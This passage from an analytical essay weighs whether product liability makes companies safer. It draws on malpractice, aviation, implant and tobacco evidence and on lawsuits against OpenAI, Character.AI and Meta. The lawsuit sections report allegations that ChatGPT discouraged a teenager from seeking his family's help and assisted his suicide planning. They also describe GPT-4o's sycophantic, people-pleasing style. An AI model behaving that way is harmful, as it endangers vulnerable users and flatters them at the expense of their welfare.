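| California SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | Yes, for at least $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees |
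| Tennessee ELVIS Act (2024) | Imitations of a person's voice or likeness | Yes |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Safety plans and incident reports by frontier developers | No, though it lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Safety plans and incident reports by frontier developers | No |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | Certain harmful or discriminatory uses of AI | No |
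| Federal Take It Down Act (2025) | Intimate images published without consent | No |

The laws in this group written specifically for frontier developers leave enforcement to officials. Companies generally prefer this because an attorney general has limited staff and must answer to voters, while private lawyers will bring any claim that pays. There are also respectable reasons for it, including that a developer might disclose fewer risks if every mistake in a safety report could lead to a private suit.

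Even a private right of action does not make every claim worth bringing. A lawyer might put in $400,000 of time and advance $300,000 in expenses for a 60% chance of winning. If the damages were only $1,000 and the court ordered the defendant to repay all $700,000 after a win, she would expect to recover $420,000 and so lose $280,000 on average. Fee awards help most when a violation is easy and inexpensive to prove, such as a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI. A family suing over a death would still depend on proving causation and winning large damages.

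### When a lawsuit leads to a new law

A lawsuit can also persuade legislators to change the rules in claimants' favor, although the models of precedent assume the public plays no part. In September 2025, Garcia testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The footnotes of Garcia (2025) cite the company's motion to dismiss and Conway's order, and her exhibits include court filings from her suit, so the case supplied evidence for a hearing long before it was due to go to trial. About two weeks later, senators from both parties introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under a federal products-liability law. By August 2026, it had not become law.

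California went further with two laws that the governor signed in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued. SB 243, which she supported, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people sue if a violation injures them. The other law stops AI companies from blaming an injury on the AI's autonomy, and LASST is using it against OpenAI. Neither law depended on a final judgment for any claimant.

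Depoorter (2016) argues in *The Upside of Losing* that some lawyers bring cases knowing that even a loss could be useful. An unfavorable ruling can show the public, through one person's misfortune, that the law is unfair, and the backlash may lead to reform. For example, if Judge Schulman ruled that ChatGPT is not a product, a California legislator could quote the ruling in support of a one-sentence bill classifying it as one.

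The history of products liability is a larger problem for the theory. Manufacturers have always been in court more often than the people their products hurt, yet from the 1960s American courts made manufacturers much easier to sue. The California Supreme Court adopted strict liability for defective products in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), and most states followed. Rubin and Martin Bailey later explained this shift while keeping part of the model, arguing in *The Role of Lawyers in Changing the Law* (1994) that tort lawyers had a lasting interest of their own and were organized well enough to pursue it. The law firms suing OpenAI could play the same role.

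But public sympathy is an unreliable substitute for a good precedent. It helps most when the victim is easy to identify with, as Garcia's son was. People who lose money to a fraudulent AI agent, or never discover that a model contributed to their injury, are much less likely to appear before a Senate committee. Companies can also weaken a bill after the public has stopped paying attention. On the day the governor signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter California bill on children's use of companion chatbots. So publicity can produce legal gains for claimants, but these gains will probably be narrower than the problem that prompted them.

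### The European alternative

The European Union has legislated answers to several questions that American claimants are still litigating. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a device or through the internet, so a European family would not have to spend 15 months arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Liability is strict, but the claimant must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage.

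The directive also reduces the developer's information advantage. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. This rule resembles the doctrine Ramakrishnan proposes for the United States. When technical complexity makes defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either or both if the claimant shows they are likely.

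The directive provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and damage to most private property. It does not cover purely financial loss, so someone defrauded by a model would have no claim under it. Companies can also defend themselves by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defense. The defense could become a major point of dispute when an AI system fails in a new way.

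European suits will not necessarily discipline developers more than American ones. The directive makes claims easier to prove, but it does not create punitive damages or American-style contingency fees. In most member states, a losing claimant has to pay at least part of the winner's legal costs, which can deter a family with a reasonable case. Consumer organizations can combine some claims under a separate EU law, but they need money too. The directive could raise a European claimant's chance of winning while leaving the number of claimants, and therefore *e*, quite low.

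## Whether liability has made other industries safer

Rules that make claims easier to win will prevent injuries only if companies respond by taking more care. It is too early to test this for AI, but other industries have faced lawsuits for decades, and legislatures have often changed the rules in some states but not others. Researchers treat these changes as natural experiments. If injuries rise by 12% in states that cap damages and by 2% elsewhere, researchers using difference-in-differences would estimate the effect of the caps at ten percentage points. This estimate is valid only if injuries would have changed equally in both groups without the caps, which is often hard to check.

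### Damage caps and hospital safety

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals increased after five states capped what malpractice victims could recover for pain, suffering and other noneconomic losses. Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted these caps between 2003 and 2005. An earlier version of the study, reviewed for Jotwell by Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, compared them with 26 states that adopted no cap in that period and put the increase at 10% to 15%. Deaths did not rise, apparently because few of the extra mistakes were serious enough to be fatal. A researcher quoted by Medical Xpress (2022) cites a similar estimate of 16%.

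This is a surprisingly large response to a weak incentive. Engstrom points out that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, most doctors carry malpractice insurance, and a doctor's premium seldom depends on her own record. Hospitals may explain more of the result than doctors do, since many large hospitals pay claims from their own funds and decide how much to spend on safety. According to Relias Media, Black also found increases in errors that are unlikely to lead to lawsuits. That looks more like a general relaxation of safety efforts than doctors weighing the legal risk of each procedure.

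The main weakness is that only five states adopted caps, all at about the same time, so some other change in their health systems could have caused the increase. The injury counts also come from billing records, which miss some injuries.

In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) examined caps over a longer period, 1979 to 2005, and found no clear effect on the quality of care. They measured hospital deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, avoidable hospital admissions, and injuries and complications in childbirth. Their basic comparison ruled out an increase of more than 7% in any of these.

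The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Neither found that caps cause more deaths, and they mostly counted different nonfatal injuries. Zabinski and Black also found that safety declined gradually after the caps. Frakes and Jena's data end in 2005, too early to show much of a gradual decline in states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005.

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than 100 findings and concludes that caps on noneconomic damages generally do not harm patients. A hospital association funded the review, but its tables include results unfavorable to caps, such as those of Zabinski and Black. Many of the studies found no clear effect, which can mean either that caps are harmless or that the data were too noisy to detect harm.

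Caps may also be a poor test of liability in general. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) point out in *Does Tort Deter?* that criminologists have found the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. A cap mostly changes severity. If 2% of victims sue before the cap and slightly fewer after it, liability was never very certain. Studies of caps therefore can't show what would happen if half of all victims sued.

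### Changing the standard of care

Frakes and Jena also studied a different kind of reform. Malpractice law traditionally judged doctors by local custom, so a doctor could give poor care without being negligent if most doctors in the area did the same. Between 1980 and 1999, 13 states and the District of Columbia began judging doctors by national standards instead. The table compares the effects of this change with those of damage caps, using estimates that control for other differences between states. A negative number means better care.

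| Measure | After a damage cap | After a national standard, where care had been worse |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | −3.8% | −9.0% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | −1.0% | −22.3% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | 0.0% | −28.6% |
| Preventable complications of childbirth | +4.2% | −42.0% |

A national standard arguably lowered what the law required in states where care had been better than average, but most measures of care there did not get worse. The reform seems to have improved the worst care without making the best care worse.

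The exact sizes of the effects are doubtful because the estimates come from a small number of states and some depend heavily on the controls. For example, the estimated fall in avoidable admissions was 47.4% without the controls. States with poor care might also have improved anyway, but Frakes and Jena found no sign that they were catching up before the law changed.

They suspect that the reform worked partly because doctors learned from it what good care was, and not only because they feared lawsuits. This implies that larger damages may do little to improve AI testing if every frontier developer tests its models poorly, because a developer that follows the industry's custom will often escape liability. A demanding standard set outside the industry could improve testing more, even if damages stayed the same.

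### Small aircraft and the care that users take

Liability can also change how careful the victims are. The US General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most product-liability claims against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this cutoff to study accidents. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any change in safety at that age should come mainly from owners and pilots.

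Plane accidents became about 13.6% less likely after manufacturers became less liable for crashes, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners retired some old planes, and pilots flew less at night and filed more flight plans. They apparently had more reason to avoid a crash because they were less likely to get compensation from the manufacturer afterward.

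The study isolates the behavior of owners and pilots, so it does not show that liability makes aircraft more dangerous overall. It leaves out the care manufacturers take in designing new planes, over which they can still be sued for the first 18 years.

The result applies to AI only where users can control the danger. The Florida pastor could have seen a doctor whatever ChatGPT told him, and someone who expected less compensation might see one sooner. A suicidal teenager is much less likely to become more careful because compensation is limited. The people shot at Florida State University had no control over how the gunman used ChatGPT, so limiting their claims could not have made them safer.

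Liability can also affect safety by changing what people buy. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90% fall in sales of new small planes to this increase, and estimate that the resulting older fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Expensive fuel and a weak economy probably also hurt sales, so liability may not explain the whole decline. But the mechanism is plausible, and lawsuits could similarly push chatbot users toward cheaper, less carefully tested models by making the best-tested ones expensive or overcautious.

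### Medical implants and products that never arrive

A company can also avoid liability by leaving a market. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. The implant maker had gone bankrupt, so DuPont was the obvious company left to sue. The company won nearly all the cases but spent years and tens of millions of dollars on them. DuPont and other large suppliers then restricted sales of their materials for permanent implants.

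*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies before and after this increase in risk. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall significantly, presumably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. The study's main limitation here is that patents measure invention, not safety, and the lost implants might have included both lifesaving and harmful ones.

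Galasso and Luo later found a narrower effect. Their 2026 paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combined data on lawsuits with data on new products from leading medical device firms. Firms, including those that had not been sued, introduced fewer new products in the categories that attracted lawsuits. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms did not patent less.

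If courts adopted the theory under which Google remained a defendant in *Garcia*, a frontier developer that licenses its model to chatbot companies would be in a position somewhat like DuPont's. It might refuse to supply models for therapy or health advice. But it earns far more from its model than DuPont earned from Teflon for jaw implants, so it has a stronger reason to stay in the market and make the product safer.

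### Accidental deaths across the states

The most striking result in favor of less liability comes from Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*. They compared accidental death rates, excluding motor vehicle deaths, across US states from 1981 to 2000, as legislatures adopted various limits on tort claims. They concluded that the reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. They attribute this to lower liability, which they say makes protective goods and services, such as medicines and emergency care, cheaper and easier to get.

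The total combines reforms with opposite effects. Four of them, including caps on noneconomic damages, were associated with about 43,000 fewer deaths. The "collateral source rule" normally stops a defendant from paying less when the victim has insurance, and two changes to it were associated with about 19,000 more deaths. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that these changes increased deaths because they sometimes let a careless defendant pay nothing.

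The reductions also depend on the choice of statistical model. When Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state's death rate to follow its own long-term trend, they no longer found benefits from limiting product-liability claims or requiring stronger evidence for punitive damages. In the main analysis, those two reforms accounted for about 28,600 of the deaths avoided, more than the net total. The harmful effect of one collateral source reform remained.

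Many of the deaths also had little obvious connection to tort law. Falls, poisonings and drownings made up about half of the deaths, while medical care and drugs accounted for only 6%. A manufacturer that sells the same product in every state also has little reason to redesign it when one state changes its law. The study is therefore better evidence about local services, such as medical care, than about products like ChatGPT.

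For motor vehicles, by contrast, Rubin and Shepherd (2006), in *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths*, estimated that the reforms led to about 7,500 more deaths. They found that limiting joint and several liability, the rule that Nguyen and colleagues recommend for generative AI, increased these deaths. But Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell after states limited the same rule. They think people take more care when they can't leave a richer defendant to pay. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about applying the rule to AI, although it would matter less where the other party at fault has no money anyway.

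### Insurance and moderate deterrence

Some places have replaced lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault insurance, under which a victim's own insurer pays and the careless driver owes little or nothing. If liability deters carelessness, drivers there should become less careful. Of the 11 studies that van Rooij and Brownlee discuss, six found 2% to 15% more fatal accidents and five found no effect. Most drivers have liability insurance under the older system too, so the reform has a smaller effect on what they personally pay than it might seem. They also have a strong reason to drive carefully under either system, because a crash could kill them.

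Van Rooij and Brownlee found the evidence inconclusive in six of the seven areas they examined. The exception was the liability of corporate directors to shareholders, where several studies found that companies with more insurance for their directors took more risks, such as overpaying to acquire other firms. These studies are interesting because they concern decisions by executives rather than by drivers or doctors. But companies choose how much insurance to buy, and those planning risky deals may want more of it, so the evidence looks less conclusive than van Rooij and Brownlee suggest.

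Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, had reached a more favorable conclusion in 1994. His *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* separates two claims that people often confuse. The strong claim, common in economic models, is that liability leads people to take exactly the precautions that are worth their cost. The moderate claim is that liability prevents a meaningful number of injuries but falls well short of that ideal. Schwartz reviewed the evidence on drivers, doctors, employers and manufacturers, and found reasonable support for the moderate claim and little for the strong one.

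Some of the best evidence comes from workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for workplace injuries whether or not they were careless. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that deaths at work would be about a third higher without it. Large employers pay premiums based on their own injury records, so they save money when fewer workers are hurt. Workers' compensation differs from ordinary tort law, but it shows that companies can reduce harm substantially when they have to pay for most injuries and their insurance premiums reflect the harm they cause.

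The evidence from product manufacturers is more ambiguous. For *Designing Safer Products* (1983), George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed large companies and found that liability influenced design more than regulation did. But it gave designers a vague signal to be careful, with no indication of how careful to be.

Schwartz's conclusion still seems about right after three more decades of research. It weakens arguments for choosing one liability rule over another because of small differences in incentives. Weil, for example, wants strict liability partly because it should affect decisions such as how long to delay a model's release. That prediction is sound if developers calculate expected damages closely, but the evidence from other industries suggests that companies respond to liability much less precisely.

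### The dispute over products liability

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that liability may not be worth its cost, even if it prevents some injuries. They focus on widely sold products, whose makers already have reason to be careful because customers avoid products they learn are dangerous and regulators can require safer designs. Liability makes these products safer only if it prevents injuries that customers and regulators would not.

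Polinsky and Shavell examined whether liability had made small aircraft, cars and the whooping cough vaccine safer, and found no good statistical evidence that it had. Small planes, for example, had been getting safer for decades, and the improvement did not speed up as lawsuits multiplied. They also estimated that delivering a dollar to a victim costs roughly another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. Rubin and Shepherd cite similar figures for the whole tort system, with costs and fees taking up to 54% of the money spent.

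Suppose liability adds $20 to the price of a product, of which $10 goes to victims and $10 to legal costs. Buyers as a group get $10 back in compensation, though their own health insurance might have covered part of it. The extra safety must therefore be worth at least $10 per product for them to come out ahead. The higher price can also stop people from buying something that would have benefited them.

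In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that three products were far too few to support such a broad conclusion, and that Polinsky and Shavell had too much confidence in markets and regulators. Customers often don't know which products are dangerous, and lawsuits are one way they find out. Regulators can be slow, short of money or too close to the industry. Goldberg and Zipursky also objected to judging the law only by its costs and benefits, because the law gives injured people a way to hold a company responsible for wronging them. Polinsky and Shavell responded that their critics still had not shown that liability made products much safer.

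Polinsky and Shavell were right to ask for evidence that liability makes products safer than regulation and market pressure already do, and Goldberg and Zipursky were right that the evidence against such an effect was thin. The products studied, aircraft, cars and vaccines, were also heavily regulated by the federal government, so they are poor guides to an industry that is not. ChatGPT is widely sold, but no federal agency has to approve a new model as one approves a new vaccine. Market pressure is also weak when the victims are strangers, since customers have little reason to leave a developer whose model helps someone else commit fraud. The argument against products liability is therefore weaker for frontier AI than for those three products, though it would become stronger if Congress created a capable regulator.

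### How cigarette makers lost after forty years

Tobacco is a useful test of whether private suits can discipline a rich industry that is determined to resist them. Smokers and their families began suing in 1954 and, by a widely cited count, had filed 813 claims by 1994, of which 23 went to trial. The companies lost two, but appeals courts overturned both verdicts, and the companies paid no damages to a smoker during those 40 years.

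Tobacco companies refused to settle and made each case as expensive as possible. J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer who defended R.J. Reynolds, wrote in a 1988 memo that they had won "by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money. At trial, the companies denied that smoking had caused the particular smoker's illness and argued that everyone knew the risks. In the best-known case, a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone in 1988. An appeals court reversed the award, and the family dropped the suit in 1992 after nine years.

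Tobacco litigation changed in 1994, when Mississippi sued the tobacco companies for the cost of treating poor smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance program. The companies had blamed smokers for their own injuries because they chose to smoke, but they could not make that argument against a state. A state was also much harder to exhaust financially than a family, and private law firms did much of the work for a contingency fee. Most other states then filed similar suits.

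In the same year, thousands of pages of internal Brown & Williamson documents, which a paralegal had secretly copied, reached journalists and a university researcher. In one from 1963, the company's top lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive. Minnesota's lawsuit then forced the industry to produce more than 30 million pages. The companies had kept some research from opponents by running it through their lawyers, but the judge ordered them to release about 39,000 documents that they had claimed were confidential legal communications. The documents also helped individual smokers. In 1996 a Florida jury that had seen some of the Brown & Williamson papers awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, who in 2001 became the first smoker to collect damages from a tobacco company.

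#### The 1998 settlement

Four states settled separately with tobacco companies for about $40 billion over 25 years. In November 1998 the largest companies settled with the other 46 states for a further $206 billion over the same period. They also accepted limits on advertising, closed their main lobbying and research organizations, paid for an anti-smoking foundation and put their documents online.

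Payments under the tobacco settlements depended on the companies' future cigarette sales, not on how many people they had already harmed, so they worked much like a tax. The payments averaged $9.8 billion a year in total, or roughly 45 cents for each of the about 21.75 billion packs Americans smoked in 1999. The largest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents on the day they signed the main agreement.

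Cigarette consumption fell by about 6% between 1998 and 1999. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. The settlement probably caused some of this, but not all of it, because smoking was already declining among adults and many states raised cigarette taxes in those years. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) estimated that the new foundation's advertising campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

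Frank Sloan, Carrie Mathews and Justin Trogdon (2004) found in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the Tobacco Industry* that tobacco companies' profits from US sales rose after the agreement. Smokers paid most of the settlement's cost through higher prices, and cigarettes did not become safer. Public health improved mainly because fewer people smoked. A similar settlement with an AI developer might make chatbots more expensive without making their answers safer, unless the payments depended on injuries instead of sales.

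It is also doubtful that the tobacco litigation taught other industries to be careful. Van Rooij and Brownlee ask whether drug companies considered liability when they promoted opioid painkillers. Purdue Pharma, at least, was marketing OxyContin aggressively both before and after the tobacco companies agreed to pay more than $200 billion.

### Which of these industries resemble frontier AI

| Setting | Similar injuries | Tracing the harm | Who bears the cost | Pace of change |
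|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | Very many, though patients differ | Good records, but few victims claim | Mostly insurers, and some hospitals | Gradual |
| Small aircraft | Hundreds of deaths a year | Federal investigators examine crashes | Manufacturers and their insurers | Planes fly for decades |
| Medical implants | Up to thousands of patients with one device | The device is known, but its role in an illness may not be | Manufacturers, or suppliers if the manufacturer fails | Years between designs |
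| Cigarettes | Hundreds of thousands of deaths a year | Clear across the population, disputed for each smoker | The companies, then smokers through prices | Very slow |
| Frontier AI | Dozens of similar chatbot suits, and many unlike harms | Often good for users, poor for strangers | Developers rich enough to pay ordinary claims | New models every few months |

In the chatbot suits, as in the implant cases, many people used the same product and can rely on the same evidence about its design. The alleged harms are easier to trace than smoking-related illnesses because the conversations survive, although a lawyer can still dispute whether a conversation caused a death. Harms such as fraud by an AI agent are closer to medical errors, which differ from one another and often go unnoticed. For these harms, the low rate of malpractice claims is a more relevant warning than the tobacco cases.

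Differences in insurance give some reason to expect liability to influence AI developers more than doctors. A doctor whose premium stays the same after a lawsuit saves little by being more careful, while a developer that pays its own claims saves the full amount of any claim it avoids. If victims sue equally often, *e* in the condition for buying a precaution is therefore higher for the developer. Large employers under workers' compensation may be a better comparison than doctors. But OpenAI and its competitors also have the money to fight claims as the cigarette makers did, and the cigarette makers kept *e* near zero for the first 40 years of tobacco litigation.

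None of these industries changes its products as quickly as AI developers do. The recent suits against social media companies may be a closer comparison, because their products also change constantly. The first San Francisco cases concern GPT-4o, and OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 before the court decided whether ChatGPT was a product. A slow case can still affect newer models if they share the feature that caused the harm, such as a tendency to agree with users. It will do much less about a danger that first appears in a model the developer replaces before discovery ends.

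## What developers changed, disclosed and withheld when sued

Frontier developers update their products so often that some safety improvement will follow almost any lawsuit by chance. Researchers test whether lawsuits caused changes at hospitals by comparing states, but that method doesn't work for ChatGPT because OpenAI usually changes it everywhere at once. They have to rely instead on when each change came, what reason the company gave and who else was pressing the company at the time.

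OpenAI's own explanation for its changes deserves some suspicion. Most American courts don't let a plaintiff use a later fix as proof of earlier carelessness, because that could discourage companies from improving their products. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of this rule doesn't apply to strict products liability. The Raines plead strict liability in a California court, so they may be able to use later fixes as evidence, which gives OpenAI a reason to describe any improvement as work it was already doing.

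### OpenAI's safeguards after the Raine complaint

The Raines sued on August 26, 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from turning to his family and had helped him plan his suicide.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) the same day, admitting that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also promised parental controls "soon". A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set a one-month deadline for those controls. OpenAI also promised to send conversations that show signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which spend longer on an answer and follow safety rules more consistently.

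OpenAI released the controls 34 days after the suit was filed, on September 29. According to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025), parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as its memory. They also get an alert if trained reviewers see signs that a teenager is in acute distress.

OpenAI did not credit the lawsuit. It wrote that the work was "already underway" and that it had begun building features for families earlier in the year. This is plausible, since 34 days is very little time to design such a system and train people to review the alerts. But OpenAI also wrote in the August post that it had planned to share more after its next major update and was doing so sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". The suit probably hastened the announcement, and perhaps the launch, of something OpenAI would have released anyway.

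OpenAI also faced pressure outside court. The day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children. On September 5, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots. They had unusual leverage because they could block OpenAI's plan to restructure its business. OpenAI names both among the officials it consulted about the controls. On September 11, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. Adam's father testified in the Senate on September 16.

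Some of this pressure came from the suit. The California and Delaware letter mentioned the death of a young Californian, and few senators would have heard of Adam if his parents had not sued. But the 44 attorneys general acted before the complaint was public. The controls probably came some months earlier because of the suit, though this is a guess.

The controls also protect only families who use them. A parent has to invite the teenager, and the teenager has to accept. The teenager can later unlink the account, though the parent then gets a notice. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) predicted that persuading teenagers to link their accounts could be difficult.

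OpenAI can also undo changes it makes voluntarily. On October 14, seven weeks after the suit was filed, Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and would now relax the limits for adults.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model most of the families blame, from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. By then the company had faced suits over the model for nearly six months. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said outside developers could keep using GPT-4o in their own products for the time being.

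OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, as quoted in Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). That figure understates the model's popularity, because only paying subscribers could choose it. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of paying users.

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it replaced the model with GPT-5 19 days before the Raines sued, but it brought GPT-4o back for subscribers who objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some users had grown attached to its people-pleasing style. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer undesirable answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Customers were asking for the more dangerous model, partly because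 of the trait that the families call a defect. Polinsky and Shavell's argument that market pressure makes products safer does not fit this case well.

The suits may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o after bringing it back. The model had few users and many serious claims against it, which made it an obvious one to drop, and each extra month could have produced more claimants among the people most attached to it. But OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day, and no prominent injury suits concerned those models, so routine housekeeping could explain the whole decision.

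### Character.AI and minors

When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, the company announced modest protections the same day, including a pop-up that directed users to a suicide hotline. Two Texas families sued that December. Three days later, Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation. The company added parental controls in March 2025, about six months before Axios described OpenAI's plans for similar ones.

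Three more families sued in September 2025. On October 29, Character.AI said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban took full effect by November 25, 13 months after Garcia's complaint. Teenagers could still use the app to make videos and stories, but they lost the feature that had made it popular.

Character.AI said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators about how open-ended chat affects teenagers, even when content filters work perfectly. It did not mention the families' suits. Regulators and lawmakers had been active. The FTC had sent Character.AI one of its seven orders in September, California's governor had signed the companion chatbot law on October 13, and, the day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

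However, much of the news coverage was about the suits, and Garcia had supported the California law and testified in the Senate. The families probably deserve more credit here than the Raines do for OpenAI's parental controls. Character.AI's earlier changes closely followed new complaints, and in May the company had failed to get most of Garcia's claims dismissed. It was also a startup facing a trial, so a few large verdicts could have threatened its survival. The suits seem to have worked largely by giving reporters and legislators a case to act on.

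### The social media verdicts and the Meta settlement

Families began suing social media companies over addiction and mental illness in early 2022, several months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Their cases had reached verdicts by 2026, so they give some idea of where the chatbot suits might lead.

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old known as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that half of the award was punitive damages and that Meta owed 70% of the total. The jury was the first to treat social media apps as defective products. Snap and TikTok had settled with Kaley before the trial. Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by challenging features such as infinite scroll and autoplay instead of other users' posts.

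Meta's $4.2 million share is about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue, although Kaley's lawyer had urged jurors to talk to the company "in Meta money". But hers was a test case for about 2,000 others. If each of those were worth $6 million, the total would be $12 billion, though many are probably weaker and some come from school districts with different losses. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

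The day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a suit brought by the state. A group of states had sued Meta in October 2023, and their federal trial began on August 18, 2026. Meta settled with them eight days later.

Meta (2026) puts the settlement at about $18 billion, paid in annual installments over ten years, and guarantees $12.7 billion of it. The guaranteed part averages $1.27 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. At a 5% discount rate, it is worth about $9.8 billion today, close to the $10 billion expense that Meta expected to record. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids* says the deal also resolves claims over the data that Facebook shared with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, so some of the money is for a different dispute.

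The required design changes may matter more than the payments. Users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, block cosmetic surgery filters and offer a feed that its algorithms don't personalize. These protections apply automatically, whereas someone has to switch on OpenAI's parental controls. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and can take concerns to the states, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

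A federal judge approved Meta's teen safety settlement the day Meta announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) reports that most changes are due within six months of the deal taking effect and the main age checks within a year. Meta denied wrongdoing.

| Change | First related suit | When it took effect | What holds the company to it |
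|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT parental controls | August 2025 | September 2025 | No court order |
| GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | August 2025 | February 2026 | No court order |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | October 2024 | November 2025 | Unknown, because the settlement terms are private |
| Meta's limits for teenagers | Early 2022 (families), October 2023 (states) | Mostly due by early 2027 | A court-approved settlement, with most terms lasting ten years |

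The voluntary changes came quickly, but the companies can reverse them. Meta's changes took much longer and will be hard to abandon. A settlement that took as long with an AI developer would stay relevant only if it covered something that persists from model to model, such as how a chatbot treats minors.

Private claimants were only partly responsible for Meta's changes. Kaley won money, while only the states obtained new designs. But her verdict came five months before the settlement and showed the states and Meta that jurors would accept the argument about design. Families and school districts still have thousands of suits pending, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), and these keep pressure on Meta.

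Meta also argued that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The settlement addresses this by making the last $5.3 billion depend on YouTube and TikTok adopting even stricter limits and paying matching sums. The same problem could weaken suits against a single AI developer, because a 15-year-old who can no longer talk to a Character.AI character can open a different chatbot, perhaps one whose maker has no money to pay damages.

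### What the suits have brought to light

Kaley's lawyers obtained Meta's internal documents and showed them to the jury. Michigan Public reports that in one, the company wrote that to "win big with teens" it had to bring them in as tweens. According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, though Instagram's minimum age was 13. Mark Zuckerberg had to testify at trial about these documents, which no journalist could have made him do.

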